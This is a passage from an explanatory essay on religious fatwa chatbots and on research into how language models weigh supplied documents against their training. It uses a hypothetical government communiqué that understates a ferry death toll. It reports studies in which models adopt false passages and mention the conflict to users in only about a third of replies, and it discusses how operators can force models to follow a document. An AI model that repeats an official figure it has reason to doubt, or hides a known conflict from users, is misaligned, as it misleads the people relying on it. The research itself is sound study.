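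A fatwa applies a general rule to one person's situation. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, in *E-Fatwa in the AI Age*, cites the maxim that a fatwa changes with time, place, people and circumstances, although the sources of the law stay fixed. A collection of past fatwas therefore contains answers to other people's questions, some of them very old. A search can find a fatwa about a similar marriage or loan, but someone still has to judge whether it applies to the person asking.

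Muftis also work within schools of law. Sunni Islam has four main schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and which one people follow varies by region. Each school derives rulings by its own method, and they reach opposite conclusions on some questions.

### Why authorities that reject AI fatwas build chatbots

Dar al-Ifta has ruled that Muslims may not rely on AI applications to obtain a fatwa. It says that the answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, that the applications follow no sound method for deriving a ruling, and that they cannot weigh the circumstances of each case. Middle East AI News' *Egypt’s Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation* covers a separate ruling against relying entirely on such applications to interpret the Quran. According to Ata (2026), in *UAE urges public to seek fatwas only from official authorities*, the Emirati fatwa council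 similarly told the public in July 2026 to seek rulings only from official institutions, though its warning was about websites, social media and unlicensed individuals.

A more accurate system would address some of Dar al-Ifta's objections, but not the one that Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, considers most important. In *Resolving Family Issues*, he argues that a mufti takes religious responsibility for a ruling and software does not. He worries most about families, because someone who reads in a chatbot's reply that a divorce has taken effect may act on it immediately.

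He nonetheless wants religious institutions to use AI to find authentic sources, summarise scholars' positions, translate, and help people phrase a question before they take it to a scholar. He distinguishes between information and a fatwa, which allows an institution to condemn AI fatwas and run a chatbot without contradicting itself. Users may find it harder to keep the two apart. Someone who describes their own marriage to the state fatwa authority's chatbot and gets a reply that cites a fatwa will probably take the reply as a fatwa.

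Demand is part of the reason to build one anyway. Dar al-Ifta's earlier app, FatwaPro, launched in June 2022 mainly for Muslims in Western countries. It had handled 6,740 fatwas by 2025, more than half of them in 2024, and receives up to fifteen questions a day. *Fatwā and AI*, a literature review, lists high volume, consistency and reach into remote areas among the advantages of chatbots. Their drawbacks include a lack of empathy. Over 60% of recent FatwaPro questions were about family matters, which ‘Ayyad thinks a machine handles worst.

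The authorities also fear that rumours and extremist interpretations will spread online if official bodies don't provide reliable religious material there. Hisham Rabie makes this argument in his Vetogate column *حصين.. هدية فضيلة المفتي للعالم الإسلامي* (2026).

### Egypt's Haseen

Haseen is Dar al-Ifta's new platform, with a website and a mobile app. Users can ask questions in everyday language and search in nine languages. Nile News' *دار الإفتاء المصرية تطلق رسميًا منصتها الإفتائية العالمية «حَصِين»* (2026) announced on 23 October that the platform would open within two days, but Rabie's column still described Dar al-Ifta as preparing to launch the app on 26 November. The website may have opened first, but the published accounts don't settle this.

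Shorouk News' *الإفتاء* (2026) gives the size of the collection in its headline as 10 million fatwas and 30 million religious and linguistic entries. The launch announcement includes the fatwas in the 30 million and links the collection to 130 years of Dar al-Ifta's work. Ten million fatwas in 130 years would be about 210 a day, so many are probably short replies to routine questions.

The Grand Mufti described the database in more detail in an interview with the newspaper Youm7. According to على (2026), in *المفتي يكشف حجم قاعدة بيانات «حصين»*, it contains Dar al-Ifta's own fatwas as well as the Quran and its commentaries, hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did), works on the Arabic language, and indexed entries from the books of all four schools. Haseen links every answer to its source. A private charity, the Abou El Enein foundation, paid a considerable part of the start-up costs.

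In the same interview, quoted by على (2026) in *مفتى الجمهورية*, the mufti describes a closed environment that restricts Haseen to its indexed sources. On his account, Haseen answers only from approved texts, but these include much more than approved rulings. The index can contain both a medieval Hanbali manual and a fatwa from last year, and only the fatwa applies the law to present-day Egypt.

The announcements describe AI as a tool for search and retrieval, but they leave unclear whether Haseen only displays stored fatwas or also writes new answers from them. How far the closed environment restricts the answers depends on which it does. If Haseen displays a stored fatwa, the user reads the mufti's own words, and a language model's training can at most affect which fatwa comes up. If a model writes a new answer from the retrieved texts, it can also add material from its training, as in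 any RAG system.

Haseen is supposed to decline a question when it finds no reliable, direct answer in its sources, or when the case needs a human mufti, for instance because the facts are complicated. These situations require different checks. A low similarity score can indicate that the index has nothing on a topic, but a question such as "Is my divorce valid?" would closely match thousands of stored fatwas. Dar al-Ifta itself investigates divorces by hearing both spouses. To decline that question, Haseen has to recognise the type of case, however good the search results are. The mufti attributes this restraint to strict training, but training only makes a refusal more likely and does not guarantee it.

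Akhbar EG's *منصة «حصين» ليست بديلًا عن المفتي* (2026) reports his view that Haseen is an aid and cannot replace scholars and muftis. Haseen is also unfinished. A follow-up on 4 December, على's *مفتى الجمهورية* (2026), reports plans for more languages and better search tools.

### ChatHPT in Indonesia and IftaSG in Singapore

Muhammadiyah, one of Indonesia's largest Islamic organisations but not a state body, has launched a chatbot called ChatHPT. Berita Harian's *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah* (2026) describes it as an AI platform for questions on worship, daily affairs and fatwas, and warns that its answers do not count as official fatwas. The name suggests that the chatbot draws on Muhammadiyah's published collection of religious decisions, the Himpunan Putusan Tarjih, which is usually abbreviated to HPT.

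In Singapore, an AI tool called IftaSG helps scholars with fatwa research rather than answering the public directly. A member of parliament had asked whether the Islamic Religious Council of Singapore (MUIS) would develop its own AI platform for religious information. MCCY's *Use of Generative AI by Muslims in Singapore* (2026), the government's reply, pointed to IftaSG, which uses curated datasets and tailored prompts. Qualified religious teachers keep control of the final rulings.

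This arrangement addresses ‘Ayyad's objection because a person takes responsibility for each ruling. A scholar can also notice when the model has relied on a fatwa from a country with different customs. But the public benefits only indirectly, through faster or better-researched fatwas. Someone with an urgent question late at night still has to wait or ask a general chatbot.

### Fanar's separate path for Islamic questions

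Far more technical detail is available about Fanar, an Arabic and English AI platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. The institute is not a religious authority, but its system has to solve the same problems. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes the component that Fanar uses to answer questions about Islam. The component was accessed more than 1.9 million times in less than a year. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) adds that the Islamic information sites IslamWeb and IslamOnline have integrated it.

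Abbas and colleagues argue that the usual design, in which a model searches once and then writes, suits only some religious questions. Someone who asks for verse 2:255 of the Quran wants its exact words, and someone dividing an estate needs correct arithmetic. Their system therefore begins with a router, a language model that labels each question with one of nine types and gives a confidence score, a short reason and a flag for whether the question needs retrieval. The router can also split a compound question into parts.

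| Type of question | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Rulings of Islamic law | Searches legal documents, and a model writes an answer with citations |
| General Islamic knowledge | Searches a broader collection, and a model writes an answer from it |
| Quran | Looks up the text in a database, or retrieves verses and documents to explain it |
| Supplications | Finds the right occasion and returns the stored text unchanged |
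| Zakat (obligatory almsgiving) | Extracts the amounts and passes them to a calculator |
| Inheritance | Passes the heirs to a calculator |
| Islamic calendar | Converts dates by rule, with a warning that local moon sightings differ |
| Prayer times | Computes them from the user's location |
| Greetings | Replies with a suitable greeting |

On 700 hand-labelled questions, the router chose the right type 90.1% of the time, so it got about 69 wrong. Some errors are more serious than others. If the router sends an inheritance question to the general search, the user may get a sensible paragraph about inheritance with the wrong fractions.

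For the Quran, another classifier decides whether the user wants a particular verse, a whole chapter, a statistic or an interpretation. If the language model returns a label outside this list, a simpler program chooses one by comparing the question with labelled examples. Verses come straight from the database. For a statistic, such as how often a word appears, a model writes a query and the database calculates the answer. This prevents the model from miscounting, though it can still write the wrong query.

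The inheritance calculator shows why some questions need fixed rules. Suppose a woman dies without children and leaves a husband and two full sisters. The husband's fixed share is 1/2 and the sisters' joint share is 2/3, which together exceed the estate:

1/2 + 2/3 = 3/6 + 4/6 = 7/6

Islamic law deals with this by reducing every share in proportion, which is called *'awl*. The husband gets 3/7 and the sisters 4/7 between them, so from an estate of 70,000, he receives 30,000 and each sister receives 20,000. A language model may well reproduce the fixed shares but leave out the reduction. The calculator applies it whenever the shares add up to more than one.

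A model still writes the answers to questions about legal rulings. It receives passages from a collection of legal documents and is instructed to state its assumptions, keep the ruling separate from the evidence and tag each piece of evidence. If the ruling depends on the exact wording of a verse, the model can use the Quran lookup instead of quoting from memory. *Fanar 2.0* reports that a new embedding model for the searches, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, found more of the relevant passages for questions that mix Arabic and English.

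*Fanar 2.0* describes a further check on quotations that combines pattern detection, fuzzy matching and verification of references. Roughly, the software spots text that looks like a quotation, finds the closest passage in the authentic source, and checks that the reference belongs to it. Fuzzy matching tolerates small differences, which helps with spelling variants but is risky for scripture, because a ten-word verse with one wrong word still matches on the other nine. It is safe to use the match to identify the verse and then print the stored text in place of the model's version.

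Abbas and colleagues tested the whole system on five benchmarks against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models. Two benchmarks had a total of 5,810 questions requiring written answers, which a language model graded. The other three had a total of 2,406 multiple-choice questions on inheritance, Islamic culture and ethics. The researchers conclude that specialised tools and evidence make answers more faithful, while the system stays "competitive" on broader knowledge. Fanar is also the language model inside the system, so the comparison with Fanar on its own gives the best idea of what the added components contribute.

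One of the written benchmarks, IslamicFaithQA, allows only one short reference answer per question. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026), apparently the paper that introduced it, includes a prompt for turning Arabic multiple-choice questions into short English ones while avoiding "hypothetical scenarios or complex ethical dilemmas". Excluding these makes grading easier but also removes many of the questions people take to a mufti.

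Other developers have focused on the search itself. *FARSIQA* (2025) has a model review the evidence it has found, list what is missing and write new searches only for the gaps. This suits a question such as how many verses are in the chapter revealed to comfort the Prophet after his uncle's death. The system must first identify the chapter, then look up the number.

### What tests of Islamic legal answers have found

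Without retrieval or checks, models can produce religious quotations that can't be traced to a source. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) tried to find the source of each claim in AI-written essays on Islamic topics. One essay stated that the Prophet often started his day by reciting the Basmala, the phrase "In the name of God". The hadith databases contained reports of him saying it before particular acts, such as eating, but no reports of this morning habit. Another essay quoted a sentence from the twentieth-century writer Mawdudi that did not appear in the common editions of his books. A third listed a real and relevant fatwa page among its references but used nothing from it.

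The Basmala example is the hardest for a reader to catch because a believer would find it plausible and it differs from the authentic reports only in the occasion.

Tests of legal knowledge have to account for differences between the schools of Islamic law. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduced FiqhQA, a benchmark built from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law that sets out each school's position. It has 120 questions in Arabic and English on subjects such as prayer, fasting, marriage and pilgrimage, with an answer for each of the four schools, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs. The researchers tested six models, naming the school in each question and providing no documents.

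GPT-4o was the most accurate, and all six models did worse in Arabic than in English, even though the sources of Islamic law are in Arabic. Part of the gap may come from the grading. On a sample of answers, two human graders' agreement score was 0.82 in English but only 0.69 in Arabic, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything under 0.67 is too unreliable to use.

GPT-4o drafted the study's questions and answers from the encyclopedia, translated them into English, took the test and graded all the answers. Humans checked the drafts and translations, and the researchers chose GPT-4o as grader because it agreed with people more often than Claude 3.5 Haiku did. It may still favour answers phrased like its own. The six models are also old by now, so the differences between their scores are more interesting than the scores themselves.

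To test abstention, Atif and colleagues used 96 of the questions and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. The basic prompt threatened the model with jail for a mistake, and a stricter version added that the user would be imprisoned and fined. Milder prompts from earlier research had produced little abstention.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Fanar abstained most appropriately, while GPT-4o tended to answer anyway. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a later benchmark with its own abstention test, cites this study's result for Gemini, which abstained 90% of the time and was wrong 1% of the time. If both figures cover all 96 questions, Gemini declined about 86, answered nine correctly and got one wrong, so about one in ten of its answers was wrong.

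*IslamicLegalBench* argues that testers should treat abstaining when uncertain as responsible behaviour rather than failure. Islamic tradition supports this view, and Atif and colleagues quote a jurists' proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. But every question in FiqhQA has an answer in a standard encyclopedia. If an official chatbot had that encyclopedia in its index and still declined 90% of the questions, its search would be seriously faulty.

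### When the approved texts disagree

One FiqhQA question is whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet prayed this way for the Negus, the ruler of Abyssinia. The Hanafi and Maliki schools treat that as a privilege of the Prophet alone and do not prescribe the prayer for others. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do prescribe it, because two authentic hadiths support it and they see no evidence for such a privilege.

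One approved corpus could contain all four positions. If the search retrieves them together, they create an inter-context conflict. An editor can't resolve it by deleting the wrong text, because none of the positions is a mistake. The disagreement also affects how to interpret an accuracy score. A model that knows nothing about the schools and always answers that the law prescribes this prayer would score 50% on the question, because two of the four schools do prescribe it.

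Users often don't name a school, so the chatbot needs a way to choose one. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) includes 800 questions that test which school a model favours by default. Each asks for the ruling on a topic without naming a school and offers four answers, all of them correct in one school or another. Congregational prayer, for example, is a duty of the community as a whole in the Shafi'i school, a duty of each individual in the Hanbali school, and only recommended in the Maliki school. Because only one answer can be picked, the test can't show whether the model would mention the disagreement when writing freely.

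Retrieval can determine by accident which schools' rulings the model uses. Suppose a user asks about the funeral prayer and the search returns the five passages worded most like the question, three from Shafi'i books and two from Hanbali ones. All five would support the prayer, so the model would write a confident answer with five accurate citations, and an Egyptian Hanafi would not learn from it that their own school disagrees. A slightly different wording of the question might bring up Maliki texts and lead to an equally well-supported answer that says the opposite.

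An operator can instead choose deliberately. It could label each passage with its school and ask users which one they follow, though many may not know. It could also give priority to its own institution's rulings. That would make Haseen's answers consistent and suit a body whose job is to issue rulings. But the platform is available in nine languages, so it may also have users from countries where another school prevails. Dar al-Ifta would then be deciding which school's position an Indonesian or Moroccan user sees first.

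The remaining option is to show the disagreement, as Fanar's inheritance calculator does. Suppose a man leaves only his paternal grandfather and one full brother. The Hanafi school gives the grandfather everything, while the majority position divides the estate equally between them. In disputed cases like this, the calculator shows both distributions side by side. This is accurate, but each heir can cite the distribution that favours him, and a judge or a mufti still has to decide between them.

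Showing every view in a prose answer carries another risk. ‘Ayyad warns that a model may combine opinions from different contexts into a conclusion that no qualified scholar would accept. On a question with several conditions, it could take the most lenient condition from each school and produce an answer that has a citation for every part but matches no school's ruling.

Even within one school, rulings from different times can contradict each other. Dar al-Ifta's ruling on AI quotes the jurist al-Qarafi, who held that applying a custom-based ruling after the custom has changed shows ignorance of the religion. A 1920 fatwa on how much a husband must spend on his wife's upkeep might be authentic and approved but useless as a guide to the amount today. Preferring recent passages wouldn't always help, since a ruling on how to perform a prayer doesn't depend on prices or customs. Someone who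 knows the law has to mark which rulings rest on custom. At one minute per fatwa, a single scholar would need about 83 years of full-time work to go through Haseen's 10 million, so software would have to do most of the marking.

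## When models follow a document against their training

Researchers study context-following by creating knowledge conflicts. They first ask a model a question without documents to find out what it learned in training. Then they ask again and supply a passage with a different answer. In the ferry accident example, the model would first answer 40. The researchers would then show it the communiqué and record whether it now answers 12, 40 or something else.

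The early results look contradictory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two well-known studies. In one, models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time, and in the other they followed the passage they were given about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to how the researchers wrote the passages, although the models also changed a great deal between the two studies.

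### Passages with swapped names

In the older study, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers and used software to replace the answer wherever it appeared in the accompanying passage. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When the researchers asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

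The model was T5, which they had trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. They counted only questions that it had answered correctly from the original text, and measured its reliance on training with a memorisation ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. The ratio ignores the other 30%, although a ministry would also object to a chatbot that gave a third death toll.

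The 47% comes from Jeripity Venkata's summary, while Longpre and colleagues reported a wide range. A model trained on common search queries went back to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and one trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the rate rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

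Training could also make models less likely to ignore the passages they were given. Models trained on badly matched passages learned to ignore passages, but adding some swapped passages to the training data cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on familiar questions.

### Coherent passages

Swapping a name in a document to make it false leaves clues to the original answer in the rest of the text. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. Given this sentence, ChatGPT answered that the capital was Washington D.C.

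The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. One named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, described a royal palace there and cited the French government's official website. Another model checked that each passage supported its false answer. They also dropped questions the tested model answered inconsistently. The tested model then had to choose between its own answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

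With two such passages and none supporting its own answer, ChatGPT kept that answer only 3.7% of the time on PopQA, a set of questions about facts such as who directed a film. This matches the 96% figure for following the passages. Across the eight models in the study, that figure ranged from 84% to 98% on the same questions. These percentages leave out "uncertain" replies. ChatGPT's answers from memory were wrong about as often as they were right, so it often lacked reliable knowledge of the answer.

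In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. Most of their prompts (47,299) paired a country with a false capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London". On a smaller set of questions about capitals, sports, books, companies and languages, they compared the effect of a bare false sentence with that of a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim. Every model followed the context more often when given the passage, by 1 to 57 percentage points and typically by 19.

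When the researchers put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, the rate at which Pythia-2.8B, an older model, followed the false sentence rose from 29% to 93%. The same filler lowered the rate in some newer models, by as much as 39 points, so length alone doesn't explain when models follow the context.

An official communiqué about the ferry would normally be coherent, which would make the model more likely to accept its figure of 12. But if a ministry took a foreign article and changed only the number, the text might still describe 40 funerals or the country's worst sinking in decades. The approved document itself would then give the model reasons to doubt the 12.

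A coherent passage that contradicts the model's answer is also much less likely to change it when the context includes a passage supporting that answer. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, it kept its answer 65% of the time overall and about 80% of the time on the most popular subjects. With two passages on each side, it kept its answer 75% of the time overall. With two passages contradicting its answer and one supporting it, it kept its answer half the time.

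When a citizen pastes a foreign article into the ministry's chatbot, the communiqué conflicts with both the article and what the model learned in training, which agree on the figure of 40. The order of the texts can also affect the answer. Llama2-7B kept its own answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 83% when it came second, though the order had little effect on GPT-4.

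### Implausible values and confident models

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how wrong a document can be before a model rejects it. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a source document, and then changed the answer in the document by varying amounts. For most numbers, they multiplied the true value by factors from 0.1 to 10. They replaced place names with a similar real name, an invented one or a joke, such as "Miameme" for Miami.

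One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Across all the topics, models followed a document less often when its answer was further from their own and when they had assigned a high probability to their first answer. When the model was right and the document wrong, Claude Opus adopted the document's answer 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. The paper's headline figure of over 60% therefore applies only to the two OpenAI models. When only the document was right, the six models used its answer 79% to 90% of the time.

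The experiment tested 2024 models, but it is useful here because it includes numbers from news reports. The communiqué's toll of 12 is 0.3 times the one the model learned in training. GPT-4o accepted a change of about that size for a skating record but rejected it for the olanzapine dose. A toll of 12 is ordinary for a ferry accident, but if the communiqué claimed that nobody had died, a model that had learned about the funerals would probably be much less likely to accept it.

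Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude Opus with four related documents added to each question. Both models adopted the wrong answer less often, but more of their replies matched neither the altered document nor what they had learned in training. Official chatbots often supply several passages by default, so an official statement may have less influence when it appears with four loosely related reports than when it appears alone.

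### Earlier answers and famous facts

In these experiments, the model usually has the document when it gives the answer that is scored. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, also tested what happens when a model has already answered in the same conversation. The study used 9,970 calls to five models and cost about US$110.

Each model first answered 450 PopQA questions without a document. It then received each question again in a fresh conversation, preceded by a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. In another version, the conversation already contained the question and the model's own answer. The next message presented the false sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed, then repeated the question.

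The questions fell into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Pages in the obscure group had at most 373 views, and those in the famous group had at least 2,893. The table shows the share of replies that adopted the false answer.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, famous facts |
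|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

Four of the five models accepted a single false sentence almost every time, even about famous subjects. Llama did so less often, partly because some of the sentences were absurd, such as one in which an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

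Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek only 40%, so the models did not always have a correct answer to abandon. In a version where the user simply reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 adopted the document's false answer 98% of the time whether its earlier answer had been right or wrong, so weak knowledge doesn't explain its behaviour. Llama adopted the false answer 83% of the time when its earlier answer had been wrong and 57% when it had been right.

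That reminder had much less effect on GPT-5.5 than a real earlier turn in the conversation, after which the model adopted the false answer only 84% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.5 and similar models treat a reminder as one more claim from the user. But only the longer conversation included the words "New source disagrees", which may have made the model less likely to accept the false answer. The experiment can't separate the effect of those words from that of the earlier answer.

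DeepSeek's figure is low partly because about a quarter of its replies in the longer conversation named neither answer. It kept its own answer only about 21% of the time. For a ministry, naming neither would still be better than a reply of 40.

Jeripity Venkata modelled the effect of fame with a logistic regression. In simplified form, it is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β · log(v + 1)

Here p is the probability that the model follows the false sentence after giving its own answer, p / (1 − p) is the odds, v is the number of monthly page views, and a and β are constants fitted to the data. For Claude, β was −0.391, so ten times as many views multiply the odds by about 0.41, assuming natural logarithms. If Claude follows the document on 95% of questions about an obscure subject, the odds are 19 to 1. For a subject with ten times as many views, the odds drop to about 7.7 to 1, or 89%, and with a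 hundred times as many, to about 3.1 to 1, or 76%.

The coefficient was negative for all five models, though Gemini's result was fragile and its rate barely changed between the groups. The paper's discussion mistakenly gives GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts as 94.6%, which is its rate for obscure ones.

Fouilhé and colleagues found the fame effect less consistently. Of their 31 models, 17 relied clearly more on memory for countries that people write about often. Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, did not show the effect. One explanation they offer is that models trained on enough text store even rare facts firmly. If so, a current model might store facts about a minor ferry accident more firmly than the PopQA results suggest.

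A chatbot could easily answer a question from memory before it retrieves a document on the subject. Suppose a citizen asks how many people died, and the router skips the search, so the model answers 40 from memory. The citizen then asks, "Is that the official number?", and the software retrieves the communiqué when the model's answer of 40 is already in the conversation.

### Telling the model which source to use

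Instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's study. For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata tested each model on the same false sentence under two instructions. One was to answer only from the document and use no prior knowledge. The other was to use its own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors.

When told to use only the document, all five models were reported to follow it every time. When told to use their own knowledge, the reported rates were 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude and 12% for Gemini, but 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. The models followed the document least often on famous facts. Claude never followed it on famous facts but did 12% of the time on obscure ones.

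Both sets of rates seem to leave out replies that named neither answer. Judging by the breakdown by fame, counting these replies would lower DeepSeek's rate from 71% to about 63% and Llama's from 51% to about 41%. With all replies counted, every rate under the document-only instruction was still at least 91%.

An operator might tell a chatbot to "answer only from the official documents." Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that this kind of instruction works less well with more demanding material. They tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller open models. For each model, they selected questions with two documented answers, one of which the model consistently gave. GPT-5.2 had 7,250 such questions. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, an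 implausible passage might attribute them to a dance party.

Even when instructed to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 chose the passage's answer about 31 percentage points less often when the passage implausibly contradicted its training than when the passage agreed with it. The open model Qwen2.5-14B chose the passage's answer 87% of the time when the passage agreed with its training, 70% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 42% when the contradiction was implausible.

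Several differences could explain why Jeripity Venkata found perfect obedience and Sun and colleagues did not. A single sentence that names a director leaves little to interpret, while the passages in *Task Matters* often required the model to paraphrase or infer. The models also had to write an explanation and choose among four options, which gave them more room to use what they had learned in training. The 31-point gap comes from deliberately implausible text, so it probably overstates the problem for a sober official statement. Still, a prompt that works perfectly on one-line facts may fail on a long report that gives the toll in a subordinate clause.

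Stronger wording did not reliably make models follow the document. When Sun and colleagues told Mistral-7B that it "MUST strictly and exclusively" use the passage, it followed plausible contradictions 54% of the time, compared with 58% under a neutral instruction. OLMo2-7B did much worse across all the tasks under the strictest wording. Both are small models, and a current one might do better.

Qwen2.5-14B's score on plausible contradictions rose from 70% to 86% when the passage also gave reasons for its answer. Repeating the passage worked about as well in the study. For the ferry, a communiqué that explains how officials counted the dead and why early reports were too high should therefore be more effective than one that gives only the death toll, and it would also be more useful to a reader.

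The opposite instruction was even harder to follow. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, it chose its trained answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer. This fell to 33.7% when the passage contradicted the answer plausibly, but only to 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. Because a document can influence the answer even when the model is told to ignore it, someone who wants to know what a model learned about the ferry should ask in a separate conversation without the communiqué.

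The same problem affects automatic checking. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers against a reference it was supposed to accept as correct. One passage advised treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil, and an answer based on it agreed with the reference that people can treat toothache at home. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, which was medically sound but broke the grading rules. A checker trained on the figure of 40 could similarly reject a reply of 12 that matches the communiqué.

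Even small changes in wording can affect whether a model follows a document or its training. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a context containing a false capital. The model gave the true capital 0% of the time in a question-and-answer format, but 95% of the time when completing a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of", followed by the country's name. They used plain text without the usual chat format, so the difference may be smaller in a finished chatbot. The result is still a good reason to test an official chatbot with many wordings, including ones that treat the answer as common knowledge.

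### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, which might make them more sceptical of false documents. Fouilhé and colleagues included three models built for reasoning but stopped every model after ten tokens, so their experiment doesn't test this.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) let the models reason and recorded the reasoning where it was available. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on advanced questions in psychology, economics and health. Of the 150 original questions, they kept the 86 that suited the experiment and that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, to make sure the models knew the material. A language model then wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer.

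When the researchers posed these as multiple-choice questions, the models usually adopted the document's answer. They rejected it mainly on a separate benchmark with openly counterfactual claims. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their original answers more often than the other three models. So the ability to reason did not stop these models from abandoning answers they had demonstrably learned.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the replies mentioned the conflict to the user. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the replies mentioned it. The psychology documents misled the models most often and also drew the fewest warnings. For Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, the reasoning mentioned the conflict considerably more often than the replies did, so users who couldn't see the reasoning missed those warnings. Sonnet 5's replies mentioned conflicts more often than its reasoning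 did.

In a further test, the researchers put the false documents into realistic requests, such as drafting a public leaflet or updating personal notes. Sonnet 5 refused more of the high-stakes requests than the other models did. GPT-5.4 usually complied and corrected the error. Across all five models, nearly all replies flagged the conflict when the documents were least plausible, but about a quarter did when they were most plausible. The models themselves had rated how plausible the documents were, so an expert might have ranked them differently.

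The chatbot could also give both figures when asked about the ferry, as in "12, according to the official communiqué, although other reports put the toll at 40". A test that checks only for the document's figure would count this as context-following. The ministry might count it as a failure, while many readers would consider it the best answer available. Luo and colleagues used no system message, so their results don't show how often a model would add such a caveat when the operator's instructions forbid it.

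### From film directors to a death toll

Most of these experiments use trivia such as film directors and capitals. The drug doses and news figures in *ClashEval* and Luo and colleagues' health questions are closer to public affairs, but none of these studies tests a government's version of a disputed event. Developers may also have trained their models to handle political subjects differently from trivia. Applying the results to the ferry is therefore an inference.

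With that caution, the model seems very likely to follow the document when a citizen opens a new conversation and asks how many people died. The search returns the communiqué, which is coherent and gives a believable number, and the system message tells the model to use only that text. A current model should almost always answer 12.

Even for trivia, the evidence shows only that models almost always follow the document. A model that follows it in all of 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, because a model with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, 10,000 conversations about the accident would produce around 300 bad replies.

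If the sinking was on foreign front pages for weeks, the model would have seen the figure of 40 many times in training. It would probably be less likely to give the document's figure instead, especially if it had already answered 40 or the user had supplied an article that agreed with that number. This is awkward for a government, because the events on which it most wants its own account repeated are often the ones that have been widely covered elsewhere.

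If an accident happened after the base model's training ended, the model has no toll from training for the communiqué to override. The best evidence on such events is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Over 14 days in February 2026, the researchers put 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reports to six commercial chatbots with web search. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. Failures to find that source caused over 70% of the errors.

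Suzgun and colleagues also switched off search for some of the chatbots. Their accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Random guessing among five options would give 20%, so the models could often infer a likely answer from older knowledge. A model that has never heard of the ferry accident could likewise guess the death toll from the size of the ship and the outcomes of similar sinkings. A communiqué should override such a guess much more easily than it would override a number the model has read in hundreds of articles.

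## How the conflict is settled inside the model, and how to force it

In the ferry example, the scores for the communiqué's 12 and the 40 from training rise and fall as the text passes through the network, and the number with the higher final score usually appears in the reply. Researchers have traced part of this process by switching off pieces of the network one at a time. They have also built methods that make the model more likely to follow the document, but most of these need more access to the model than a commercial customer gets.

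### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

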